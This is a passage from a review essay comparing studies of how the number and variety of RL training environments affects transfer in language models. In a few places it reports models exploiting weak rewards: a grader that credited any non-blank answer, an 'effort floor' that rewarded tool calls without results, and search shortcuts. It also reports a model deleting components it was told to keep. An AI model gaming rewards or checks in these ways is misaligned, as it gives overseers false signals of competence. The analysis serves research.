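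Zeng and colleagues call each of their 400 programs an environment. Under the stricter scheme of *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, the programs are closer to types of task, because in all of them the model only writes an answer.

Each program has a difficulty level. For sorting, the level sets the length of the list, which is three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about 20 at level 20. Training starts at level 0 and then adapts:

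1. The training program draws problems evenly from the levels currently in use.
2. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the hardest of these levels, the program checks how many succeeded.
3. If at least 90% did, it adds the next level. Otherwise it resets the count and carries on.
4. It keeps at most four levels in use, so the easiest one drops out when a fifth arrives.

The program adjusts difficulty separately for each kind of puzzle, which keeps most problems from being too easy or too hard to learn from. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle, either sorting or multiplication, with adaptive or fixed difficulty. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 and 1, the model mastered everything and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, it learned slowly because few of the problems were at a useful difficulty. Adaptive difficulty gave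 the best results on other kinds of puzzle. Setting a good range by hand would be hard for a large collection, since after 400 steps of training on 256 kinds of puzzle together, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across them.

### Why unlimited problems of one kind weren't enough

For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 of the 400 kinds of problem for testing. From the rest, they formed training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The first set had only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added 12 more kinds, including logic and network problems. They trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on each set under identical settings. On 2,500 problems of the 50 unseen kinds, all four models consistently scored higher when trained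 on larger sets.

The multiplication program could generate unlimited problems and made them harder as the model improved, so models trained on it alone had as much practice as the others. They still did worse on unseen puzzles. Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern with CoinRun levels. The theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues would also predict this result, because multiplying longer numbers doesn't exercise every skill that a logic puzzle needs.

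The test puzzles were fairly similar to the training puzzles, though. Judging by the names in the paper's lists, the test set includes a Countdown number game, a Skyscraper puzzle and a minimum spanning tree problem (finding the cheapest way to connect a network), and the 256 training kinds include a close relative of each. None of these relatives is in the set of 16, so some of the improvement in the last step may come from practice on near-copies of the test puzzles. Zeng and colleagues used only one set of each size, and multiplication may be a poor choice for a single training puzzle. Repeating the experiment with several random sets of each size would show how much the choice matters.

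A second experiment used tests much further from the puzzles. It started with ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with RL for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic and other subjects, until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 kinds of puzzle for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points. None of the puzzles imitated the benchmarks, so the gain from training on them is transfer.

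The comparison shows that a model can stop improving on one large collection of problems and still learn from another. A developer who sees such a plateau could easily conclude that the model has reached its limit when the training data is the cause. The comparison doesn't show that the number of environments made the difference, because the puzzle training also brought fresh problems and adaptive difficulty.

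In a third comparison, which used a model that hadn't yet had any RL for reasoning, training on the puzzles gave higher scores than training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of hard mathematics problems. The difference averaged about 2 points over the same six benchmarks. Building DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours. Zeng and colleagues call their approach far more cost-efficient, but they don't say how much the labour of writing 400 programs cost. They tried to get leading language models to write the programs and found it hard to keep the quality high without people checking, particularly for graders that had to handle many forms of answer.

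### Four kinds of coding exercise

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, held the number of problems fixed and varied the number of kinds. They used four kinds of exercise about short programs:

- Induction: the model sees a description and some inputs with their outputs, and writes the program.
- Abduction: it sees the program and an output, and finds an input that produces it.
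- Deduction: it sees the program and an input, and works out the output.
- Fuzzing: it sees the program and a test, and finds a valid input that makes the test fail.

Sancaktar and colleagues at Meta trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems of each kind. They repeated each run three times. A large language model wrote the problems, checked how often a weaker setting of the same model solved them, and revised them to be harder or easier.

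The mixed copy, trained on all four kinds, did clearly better on two mathematics tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, it was slightly behind with one attempt per problem and ahead when one success in ten attempts was enough. The induction copy got better at easy contest problems but worse at medium ones, a tradeoff the mixed copy didn't show.

The same trends appeared in a comparison with a copy trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The mixed set produced better results on mathematics, though it had 5,000 fewer problems and all of its problems were synthetic. A Llama model of the same size gave a similar result. More real problems didn't help much either. With the same total amount of training, the Qwen model's performance levelled off early whether it trained on 25,000 real problems or 81,000. Adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the 25,000 real ones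 improved its coding, but its mathematics stayed the same or got slightly worse, and improved only with different kinds of exercise.

This is good evidence that a mixture of tasks can beat a larger number of tasks of one kind, but it doesn't show that four kinds are better than one in general. Deduction tasks involve working out a program's output by hand, which resembles arithmetic, so they alone might have produced the whole gain in mathematics. Training a separate copy of the model on each kind would test this. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that different environments help different skills. Difficulty may also have contributed, because the four kinds may not have been equally hard, and the researchers found elsewhere in the study that too many easy problems hold a model back.

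### One invented world

Training in a single environment can transfer well to tests that require the same skill. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for information in a fictional world that shares no facts with the real one. A program invents people, links them by family and friendship, and writes a short article about each from templates. The model must search the articles several times to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", which can have up to seven such links. The program generates the questions and answers without a person or language model, so producing more costs almost nothing, and the answers are correct by construction.

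Kabra and colleagues trained four models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on about 55,000 questions, each seen once. The models did as well in a new fictional world as in the training world when the two were the same size, and only slightly worse when the new world was ten times larger. They also improved on six real-world search benchmarks, scored by how much the words in their answers overlapped with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. On FRAMES, where questions can need up to 15 steps, it rose from 16.2 to 35.4.

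They compared training in the fictional world with training on the same number of real questions, based on Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real questions worked better on the three benchmarks drawn from the same 2018 text, with an average of 56.7 against 52.2, but the fictional world worked better on three newer and harder ones. Two of those benchmarks ask the same questions, one about real things and the other about invented ones. The untrained model scored about 8 points higher on the real version, probably because it remembered some of the facts. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training in the fictional world closed it. These results suggest that the fictional world worked better on the newer benchmarks because the model couldn't rely on memory and had to learn to search.

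All of this transfer was from one search problem to another. The tool worked the same way in each, and both the fictional and the real questions required chains of lookups. The models may also have gained simply from learning to use the search tool, since some started very low (Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 on one benchmark). Kabra and colleagues therefore show that a model doesn't need to practise in many worlds to search a new one, but not that search practice helps with anything else. They also didn't vary the number of worlds.

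Adding training questions that compared two people improved the models on real comparison questions but not on other real questions. Adding questions with extra conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading", made transfer worse. The models learned to use the whole question as a search query, because a rare hobby often brought up the right article on the first search. They stopped breaking questions into steps, which is the skill the real benchmarks test. More variety in training questions can therefore hurt transfer if it gives the model an easier way to score.

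### Tool environments by the hundred

The experiments with puzzles and short programs have little in common with office work. Tool environments, which give the model functions to call and a database that the functions change, are closer to it. To book a hotel, for example, the model first has to call a function that lists hotels, because the booking function needs the hotel's identification number, which a customer wouldn't know.

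Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used AI agents to build 85 environments containing 842 tools across seven areas, including travel, finance and office work. One agent searched for documentation of real services, another wrote the code and a third tested it. Xu and colleagues trained models first by imitation on 1,622 example conversations, then by RL on another 953. They measured progress on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model makes the right function calls over a long exchange.

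Xu and colleagues repeated the training with 50 and 75 randomly chosen environments. Scores rose at each step for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they report diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10, so the first would have helped 2.5 times as much even if every environment contributed equally. Three set sizes this close together can't show where the curve flattens. The smaller sets presumably also supplied fewer example conversations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more data. Most of the total gain came from imitation rather than RL. Imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score from 33.5% to 44.25%, and RL added another 4.25 points.

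Xu and colleagues also compared their models with ones that other groups had trained in larger collections of environments, including *EnvScaler* (2026), which has 191, and Agent World Model, which has 526. The table gives the percentage scores they measured, where "overall" is the average across four benchmarks of tool use.

| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | BFCL multi-turn, 4B model | BFCL multi-turn, 8B model | Overall, 4B model | Overall, 8B model |
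|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| *EnvScaler* | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 51.9 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

The largest collection produced the weakest trained models, so the size of a collection is a poor guide to the resulting model's performance unless everything else is equal. Because the groups used different training recipes, this result doesn't mean that extra environments do harm.

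Results on τ²-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, hint that training mostly helps with services like the ones it includes. The benchmark simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After training with EnvFactory, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 32% to 44% on the airline tasks and from 43.0% to 43.9% on the shop tasks, but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on the telephone tasks. The telephone score also fell for the two smaller models, though only slightly for the middle one. EnvFactory's seven areas include travel and commerce, but telecommunications isn't listed. The model trained on Agent World Model's 526 environments got better at the telephone tasks and worse at the other two. Judging by the percentages, the test probably has 114 telephone tasks, so that model's gain at 8 billion parameters is only about four tasks.

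*Agent-World* (2026), a separate project despite the similar name, reports results over a much wider range, with training sets of 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 tool environments. Across that range, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500. It kept rising from 500 to 1,978, but by less and less, even though the number of environments nearly quadrupled. The score on the web search test rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. A model that starts at 7% may have had trouble using the search tool at all, so some of the early jump could come from learning basic procedure.

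Model size may affect whether a model can benefit from extra environments. *EnvScaler* found that imitation helped models of every size, while the results of RL depended on the model. The paper suggests that small models are more easily misled by noisy rewards and learn strategies that don't carry over to unseen environments. If so, experiments on small models would understate how much a large model could gain from the same environments.

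### When extra environments lower the score

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports that, for agents that work with images as well as text, success on unseen environments rose and then fell as the number of training environments grew. The first version of the experiment kept total training the same, so agents trained less on each environment as the number grew, which could have explained the fall. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 256 training samples for every environment. Success still peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

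Success on environments like the training ones fell as well, from 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160. The larger set therefore seems to have hurt the model's learning in general, not only transfer. Choosing a better mix of environments worked better than training on all of them with the same 256 samples each. Zeng and colleagues saw no such fall up to 256 kinds of puzzle, possibly because their training program adjusted the difficulty of each kind separately and discarded problems that gave no signal. Without those controls, much of the training on a large mixture could go to environments that the model can't yet learn from.

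Environments can also be faulty, and a count that includes broken ones overstates the variety of the training. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, checked two public collections of generated puzzles and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in one, Reasoning Gym, and in nine generators in the other. One grader gave full marks for any answer that wasn't blank. RL with that grader would teach a model nothing useful, and might teach it that any answer will do. The researchers had corrected their own collection several times before comparing it with the others, so the comparison is uneven, as they note.

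The same study also tested each collection in supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model, where it made up 20% of the training text and the rest stayed the same. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the model scored 33.1 without puzzles, 39.2 with Reasoning Gym's 105 kinds and 41.7 with the 50 kinds in *Reasoning Core*. Within Reasoning Gym, though, having more kinds usually helped. When Sileo and colleagues cut it to 50 tasks chosen for their results on a separate test, the model did better on one benchmark and worse on most others.

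### Which environments, and how many

In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 520 environments, programs that generate problems about pictures, such as reading a chart, folding a cube or counting hidden objects. They used Zeng and colleagues' adaptive difficulty method. They sorted the environments into five groups, then trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each group and another on all 520. They didn't plot performance against the number of environments. The table gives each copy's average score across the external benchmarks, in percent.

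| Training environments | Number | Average score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.61 | |
| Patterns and logic | 104 | 52.76 | +0.15 |
| Spatial reasoning | 111 | 53.84 | +1.23 |
| Counting | 30 | 53.98 | +1.37 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 54.44 | +1.83 |
| Charts and diagrams | 144 | 54.59 | +1.98 |
| All five groups | 520 | 55.23 | +2.62 |

Training on the 30 counting environments produced about half the gain of training on all 520, and more than training on either of two groups over three times as large. The gains from training on each of the five groups separately add up to 6.56 points, far more than the 2.62 from training on all the environments together, so the model must have learned much of the same thing from different groups. This resembles Yin and colleagues' short runs, where almost any training produced similar gains. The pattern and logic puzzles are an exception,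 since training on them produced almost no gain on average.

Breadth also helped on PuzzleVQA, a test of visual patterns. All five narrowly trained copies scored lower than the starting model, including the one trained on patterns, while the copy trained on all 520 scored 0.9 points higher. A narrow set that raises the average may still damage some skills that a broad set preserves, which a developer looking only at averages would miss.

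Yang and colleagues argue that transfer depends more on the reasoning a task needs than on how its pictures look. Their most striking example is a maze test, where the copy of the model trained on mathematics gained 20 points and the copy trained on spatial reasoning gained 16.7. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 30 mazes, so the difference would be a single maze. They also chose tests with clear gains to illustrate their argument, so these examples are weaker evidence than the averages.

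Developers can also choose environments that target a model's current weaknesses. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared three sources of coding environments, using up to 300 from each, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Environments that its system designed around the model's current limits helped more than the same number of existing or generated ones. The system extracted skills from attempts in the environments and gave them to the model to look up later, without RL or any other change to the model itself. The study therefore supports choosing environments carefully but can't show how much a model would learn from training on them.

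### Comparing the curves

The studies measure different things on both axes, as the table shows.

| Study | What increased | How far the test was from training | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Kinds of puzzle, 1 to 256 | Unseen puzzles from the same collection | Rose throughout |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Kinds of coding exercise, 1 to 4 | Contest programming and mathematics | Mathematics rose, code was mixed |
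| Xu and colleagues | Tool environments, 50 to 85 | Another test of tool use | Rose, range too narrow to show flattening |
| *Agent-World* | Tool environments, 0 to 1,978 | Four tests of tool use | Rose steeply to 500, then slowly |
| *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* | Environments with images, up to 160 | Unseen environments | Peaked at 60, then fell |
| Yang and colleagues | One group of 30 to 144, or all 520 | External picture benchmarks | All 520 best, little relation to number among the groups |

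These results can't be plotted on a single graph because the studies count different things as environments. Zeng's 256 are puzzles, such as a sorting puzzle that takes one written answer, while *Agent-World*'s 500 are tool environments, which involve a database and a series of calls. The studies also treat the amount of practice differently. Zeng and colleagues and Sancaktar and colleagues kept it the same, which shows whether variety helps for a given amount of computing. A developer who buys more environments would usually also train for longer, and so could get a different curve.

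A flat curve can mean that the model has learned most of what the test requires, or that these environments can't teach the rest. In the toy coverage model, the curve flattens because little is left to learn. *Agent-World*'s curve flattens at an average of 38.5%, when much is left to learn. Perhaps the remaining tasks need skills that none of the 1,978 environments includes, or the model was too small or had too little training. A developer would build different environments in the first case and spend more on computing in the other two, but couldn't choose between them from the curve alone.

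The flattening looks less severe when environments are counted in doublings. *Agent-World* doubled its environments between five and six times in going from 10 to 500, but only about twice in going from 500 to 1,978. The smaller gain over the last stretch is therefore consistent with a fairly steady gain per doubling, like the one Amodei describes for training time. Even a steady gain per doubling gets expensive when people build the environments, because each doubling requires as many new environments as already exist. The expense matters less if a program or an AI agent can write them, as *Agent-World*, *EnvFactory* and *TRON* suggest is possible for tools and puzzles, provided that someone checks the graders.

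The curves are also better evidence of transfer when the tests differ more from the training. The steepest ones come from tests close to the training, such as new tools after practice with tools. Zeng's gain of 3.37 points on established benchmarks and Yang's gain of 2.62 on external ones came from training on hundreds of environments that look different from the tests. These modest gains suggest that a few hundred generated puzzles teach some general reasoning but won't by themselves produce a model that can do unfamiliar jobs.

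### Larger models and more realistic work

Zeng, Xu, Sancaktar, Yang and their colleagues all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer when they compared numbers of environments, and one of Zeng's runs took 350 to 1,500 GPU-hours. Leading laboratories train far larger models for far longer. A larger model might stop improving after fewer environments because it learned more in pretraining. It might also learn more from each environment, if *EnvScaler* is right about small models and noisy rewards, and so keep improving for longer as environments are added. These results could therefore overstate or understate how many environments would help a frontier model.

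The environments were also simple. None of these experiments trained models on varying numbers of realistic environments, up to thousands, where the work takes hours, such as preparing a company's accounts or running a legal case, and then tested them in an occupation absent from training. A convincing experiment would need a frontier model, held-out occupations chosen before training began, and several random sets of environments at each size, to separate the effect of how many environments were used from the effect of which ones. A laboratory with that many environments could run it by leaving some out of a training run, but the resulting model might be worse at the omitted work.

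## Experiments with agents that use tools and computers

Most experiments that varied the number of training environments used small models and simple tasks. Surge AI, Amazon and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi have published results for models with 100 billion to a trillion parameters, trained on work such as repairing software, serving customers and preparing spreadsheets. The companies mostly trained on one fixed collection of tasks, so their results show how far the gains from that collection transfer, but not how transfer grows with the variety of training tasks.

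### From coding to other coding

The smallest transfer is from one kind of coding task to another. In Surge AI's coding run, Mehta and colleagues started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model that already specialised in programming. They trained it on 1,000 tasks in code repositories and 700 terminal tasks, each of which requires a concrete result in a working command-line environment. The model went through the collection once, with eight rollouts per task, for a total of about 13,800 rollouts. That is less than 1% of the number in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The table gives the model's scores on six outside tests, with the likely range of the true gain.

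| Test | Tasks | Difference from the training | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
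| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | As Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Projects of many hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted the two as one and pooled the results over five sets of tasks. The pooled gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The training very probably improved the model on unfamiliar coding tests, although the size of the gain on any one test is uncertain. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, because Surge AI did only one.

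The Terminal-Bench 2.1 gain is particularly uncertain because its "before" score comes from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, and Surge AI did not run the starting model on that test. If Surge AI's own score had differed from the public one by as much as it did on DeepSWE, but in the opposite direction, the gain would have been about 10 points.

The starting model's failures on DeepSWE suggest why so little practice helped so much. Of its 83 failed attempts, 59% passed at least four-fifths of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% broke nothing that already worked. On one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly all of the feature but defined two functions in the wrong place. It failed only the 16 of 137 tests that required those functions to be where the instructions specified. After training, it passed all 137.

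Mehta and colleagues found three other recurring differences when they compared attempts at the same task before and after training:

- The starting model tested the cases its own program already handled. After training, it took its test cases from the instructions.
- It sometimes broke existing features while adding new ones. On one website task, it deleted two components that it had been told to preserve.
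- Where it had nothing to check its answer against, it sometimes built a check on the same mistaken assumption as the answer. After training, it made independent checks. For example, it had to write a decompressor without a reference program, so it first wrote a compressor and confirmed that the two undid each other.

The training reward favours all of these habits, since it gives credit for each requirement met and none to a rollout that breaks an existing feature. Because the model can't see the grader, careful testing is its best way to find its own mistakes.

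The trained model took fewer steps, so its success didn't come from simply working longer. The median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. It may have written more at each step, though, so it may not have used less computing power.

These coding tests cover a range of subjects, and Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, hardware and media. Like the training, though, they always give the model precise instructions and use a program to check the result. The run is therefore good evidence that finishing habits carry over to new software, longer projects and unfamiliar harnesses, but it provides little evidence about work where the request is vague or no program can check the answer. Careful finishing also wouldn't help much in fields where the model lacks the knowledge to get most of the way there, and many of the jobs for which developers might build environments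 could be in such fields.

### From one set of tools to another

Surge AI ran a similar experiment in customer support (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*). It trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated company support department with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. After the model went through the training tasks once, its score on held-out tasks in the same simulation rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

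*Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a workshop abstract with the same two scores, adds that the model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and came close to GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting (36.86%). The gain took only one pass, which is impressive but also suggests that part of it came from familiarity with this particular company's records and tools.

The gains on outside tests were smaller:

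- 7.4 points on the shop tasks of τ²-Bench, which are also customer service.
- 6.8 points on Toolathlon (its full name is the Tool Decathlon), which has long tasks that combine many applications.
- 4.5 points on the part of BFCL that tests making several function calls at once.

The shop tasks and parallel calls are only parts of larger benchmarks, and a model can improve on one part while getting worse on another. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with tool environments, training improved the largest model's results on τ²-Bench's airline tasks but lowered them on its telephone-company tasks.

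Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment for the transfer. Testing a model before and after training in one simulation can't show which of these mattered. Realism may matter less than they think, because training on Sokoban puzzles transferred well in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Surge AI could test the claim by training a second copy of GLM 4.6 in a cruder simulation with the same number of tasks.

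Amazon's researchers also found gains on unfamiliar tools. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a 106-billion-parameter base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, through eight stages of post-training and measured the effect of each. In the general tool-use stage, the model was trained on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments. Its score rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, a set of 1,000 tasks that use 36 real tool servers, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on τ²-Bench's shop tasks.

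Those 2,000 tasks came from Agent World Model, the same collection that produced the weakest trained models in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so the environments alone evidently don't determine how much transfers. Chang and colleagues used a model more than ten times as large as the ones in that comparison, and they discarded about 8,000 of the 10,000 tasks. They dropped tasks that neither a strong teacher model nor their own model ever solved, as well as those their own model always or never solved. Either the larger model or the task selection could explain the better result. A developer whose model transfers poorly may therefore need to choose tasks more carefully before building more.

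A later stage trained the model to search the web, using about 2,200 questions and an internal Amazon search engine. The tests used a search engine the model had never trained with, and its scores still rose by 3.0 to 5.4 points on three benchmarks of hard factual questions. A new search engine is a small change, but the result counts against the worry that models learn only the quirks of the tool they train with.

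### From office work to software

The best-known claim of transfer between domains comes from an experiment described in two Surge AI papers. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests an office-trained model on several kinds of work, while *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software. Both papers start from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, use the same numbers of training and held-out tasks, and report identical scores on all four tests they share, so they should count as one piece of evidence for transfer. Each reports only a single full training run.

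The 363 training tasks fall into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web research and file management. None involves software engineering. In a typical task, the model might review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew. To do this, it has to find contracts, collect usage data, convert prices to a common basis and notice cancellation deadlines. A successful rollout usually takes 30 to 40 turns.

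These tasks were too hard to start RL on directly. Given four attempts per task, the starting model fully solved only 16.8% of tasks at least once. The researchers therefore trained it to imitate 3,000 successful rollouts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, before RL, and gave partial credit during RL. The table shows the model's scores before imitation and after RL.

| Test | Relation to the training | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
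|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | Same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks, some of the same tools | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL | Function calls | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs and features | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The Toolathlon gain is partly near transfer, since the training collection reused some of that benchmark's tool code. The Terminal-Bench 2 gain is only two or three of its 89 tasks, so chance could easily explain it. The claim that training on office tasks improves software engineering therefore depends mostly on the SWE-Bench Pro result.

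Neither paper gives confidence intervals, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The trained model solved 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the starting model had failed. Its total rose by only about 42, so it must also have failed about 35 tasks that the starting model had solved. If training had made no difference, a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would be very unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. The two models therefore probably differ, but this calculation doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same gain.

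A gain of 5.8 points closes about 7% of the gap between 20.5% and a perfect score. We can use the toy coverage model to see what that might mean for the number of environments. If the 27 office categories count as 27 types, each type closes a share *t* of about 0.003 of the gap on the others, and a developer would need to train on roughly 800 types to close 90% of the average gap. The uncertainty in the gain alone gives a range of about 500 to 1,600 types. The office categories also overlap, and one run on one model can't establish a general rate. Still, the calculation shows how training on office work can produce a real gain on software while hundreds more types of training are still needed.

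When the researchers continued RL for a second and a third pass over the same 363 tasks, results stopped improving and then got worse. They suspect overfitting, and suggest that more varied tasks may be more useful than more repetition. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models could train on the same mathematics problems 25 times without significant harm. The results may differ because long office tasks contain more details to memorise, or because the collection was small. In either case, this model seems to have gained most of what it could from a few hundred long tasks in one pass under this recipe.

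### Checking, keeping track and finishing

Ritchie and colleagues think the office-trained model learned to organise its work better. They examined all 103 tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro, and sorted the differences into four categories.

- Choosing the right immediate goal. One office task asked how often homepage clicks led to store visits. The starting model divided the numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided them correctly.
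- Keeping track of what it has found. The starting model threw away spreadsheet values because they came from formulas, though the report needed them. The trained model reopened the file to read the calculated values.
- Holding on to requirements. While planning a student's courses, the starting model noted that every course had to be at second-year level, then chose a first-year course while fixing a different problem.
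- Checking the result. In a library task, the starting model extracted 44 books, confirmed that its own file contained them and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the records and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors.

They report similar cases in software. In one, the starting model moved some functions to a new location and checked only that they existed there. The trained model also searched for code that still used the old location.

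These examples illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it. The 103 cases include only tasks where training helped. In the 35 or so SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model newly failed after training, it might have lost track or skipped checks. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, traced the causes of failure, and the researchers developed the four headings as they reviewed its reports. They say the headings are an interpretation and overlap.

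The statistics for all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are more convincing because they don't depend on the outcome. The share of attempts in which the model ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Repeated material fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what it read, and the average number of lines it added fell from 415.5 to 111.7. The office tasks didn't involve software tests, so the increase in testing looks like a general habit of checking, adapted to code.

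But the share of attempts with a test rose by 36 points, while the share of tasks solved rose by only 6. Most SWE-Bench Pro tasks must have needed something besides testing that office practice didn't supply, perhaps knowledge of the codebase or skill at finding the right design. This weakens the idea that a narrow set of environments could teach work habits and pretraining could supply the rest, at least for a model of this size.

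Finishing is the least certain of the habits, because the training rewarded it directly. Rollouts that met fewer than half of a task's criteria received a minimum reward, which Mehta and colleagues call an effort floor. This minimum was the sum of 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. A rollout that met none of the criteria could therefore earn 0.40, as much as one that met four out of ten.

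Mehta and colleagues concede that the floor may explain some of the increase in attempting and finishing tasks, and they didn't train a copy of the model without it. Ritchie and colleagues describe the reward simply as the fraction of criteria met. The floor didn't reward checking results or remembering requirements, so it is less likely to explain changes in those behaviors.

### From coding agents to mathematics and science

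Xiaomi makes a broader claim about the opposite direction. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that trained by RL on a very large set of tasks:

| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90,000 | Real | Real |
| Coding | 30,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| Web search | 150,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

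In the coding part of this training, Xiaomi trained the model on about 120,000 environments. The share of software issues it solved on SWE-Bench Verified and on the benchmark's multilingual version rose significantly from its level before RL. Xiaomi says that the coding practice also raised scores outside software engineering, on other tool-use tasks, mathematics, contest programming and general reasoning. It concludes that such training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

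Other work from Xiaomi suggests that the transfer had limits. The company trained separate specialist copies of the model for coding, search, tool use, mathematics and other areas, then trained one final model to imitate them all. It says it did this because improving one skill tends to damage others, which it calls a see-saw effect. If coding practice had improved mathematics as much as Xiaomi wanted, it would have had less reason to train a mathematics specialist.

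Xiaomi also compared the starting model with the best teacher it had for each test. RL specialists did better on SWE-Bench Verified (74.2% against 67.8%) and on the 2025 AIME (93.9% against 89.3%). On three broad exams of knowledge and science, including GPQA, which consists of expert-written science questions, the best available teacher was the starting model. If Xiaomi considered the coding specialist for those exams, training on 120,000 coding tasks did not improve its scores on them. The claim of broad transfer may still hold for tasks that depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.

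Amazon's pipeline provides more detailed evidence because Chang and colleagues also tested some unrelated skills after most stages. The table shows the changes in points for three stages.

| Stage | Tests of what it practised | Tests of other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFBench +14.0, IFEval +4.0 | GPQA +3.2, AIME 2025 −1.2 |
| General tool use | MCP-Atlas +7.8, τ²-Bench shop tasks +9.8 | GPQA +3.0, LiveCodeBench +2.2, IFEval +1.4, AIME 2026 +0.5 |
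| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified +2.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 +1.4 | LiveCodeBench +2.3, AIME 2026 −0.2, IFEval −0.5 |

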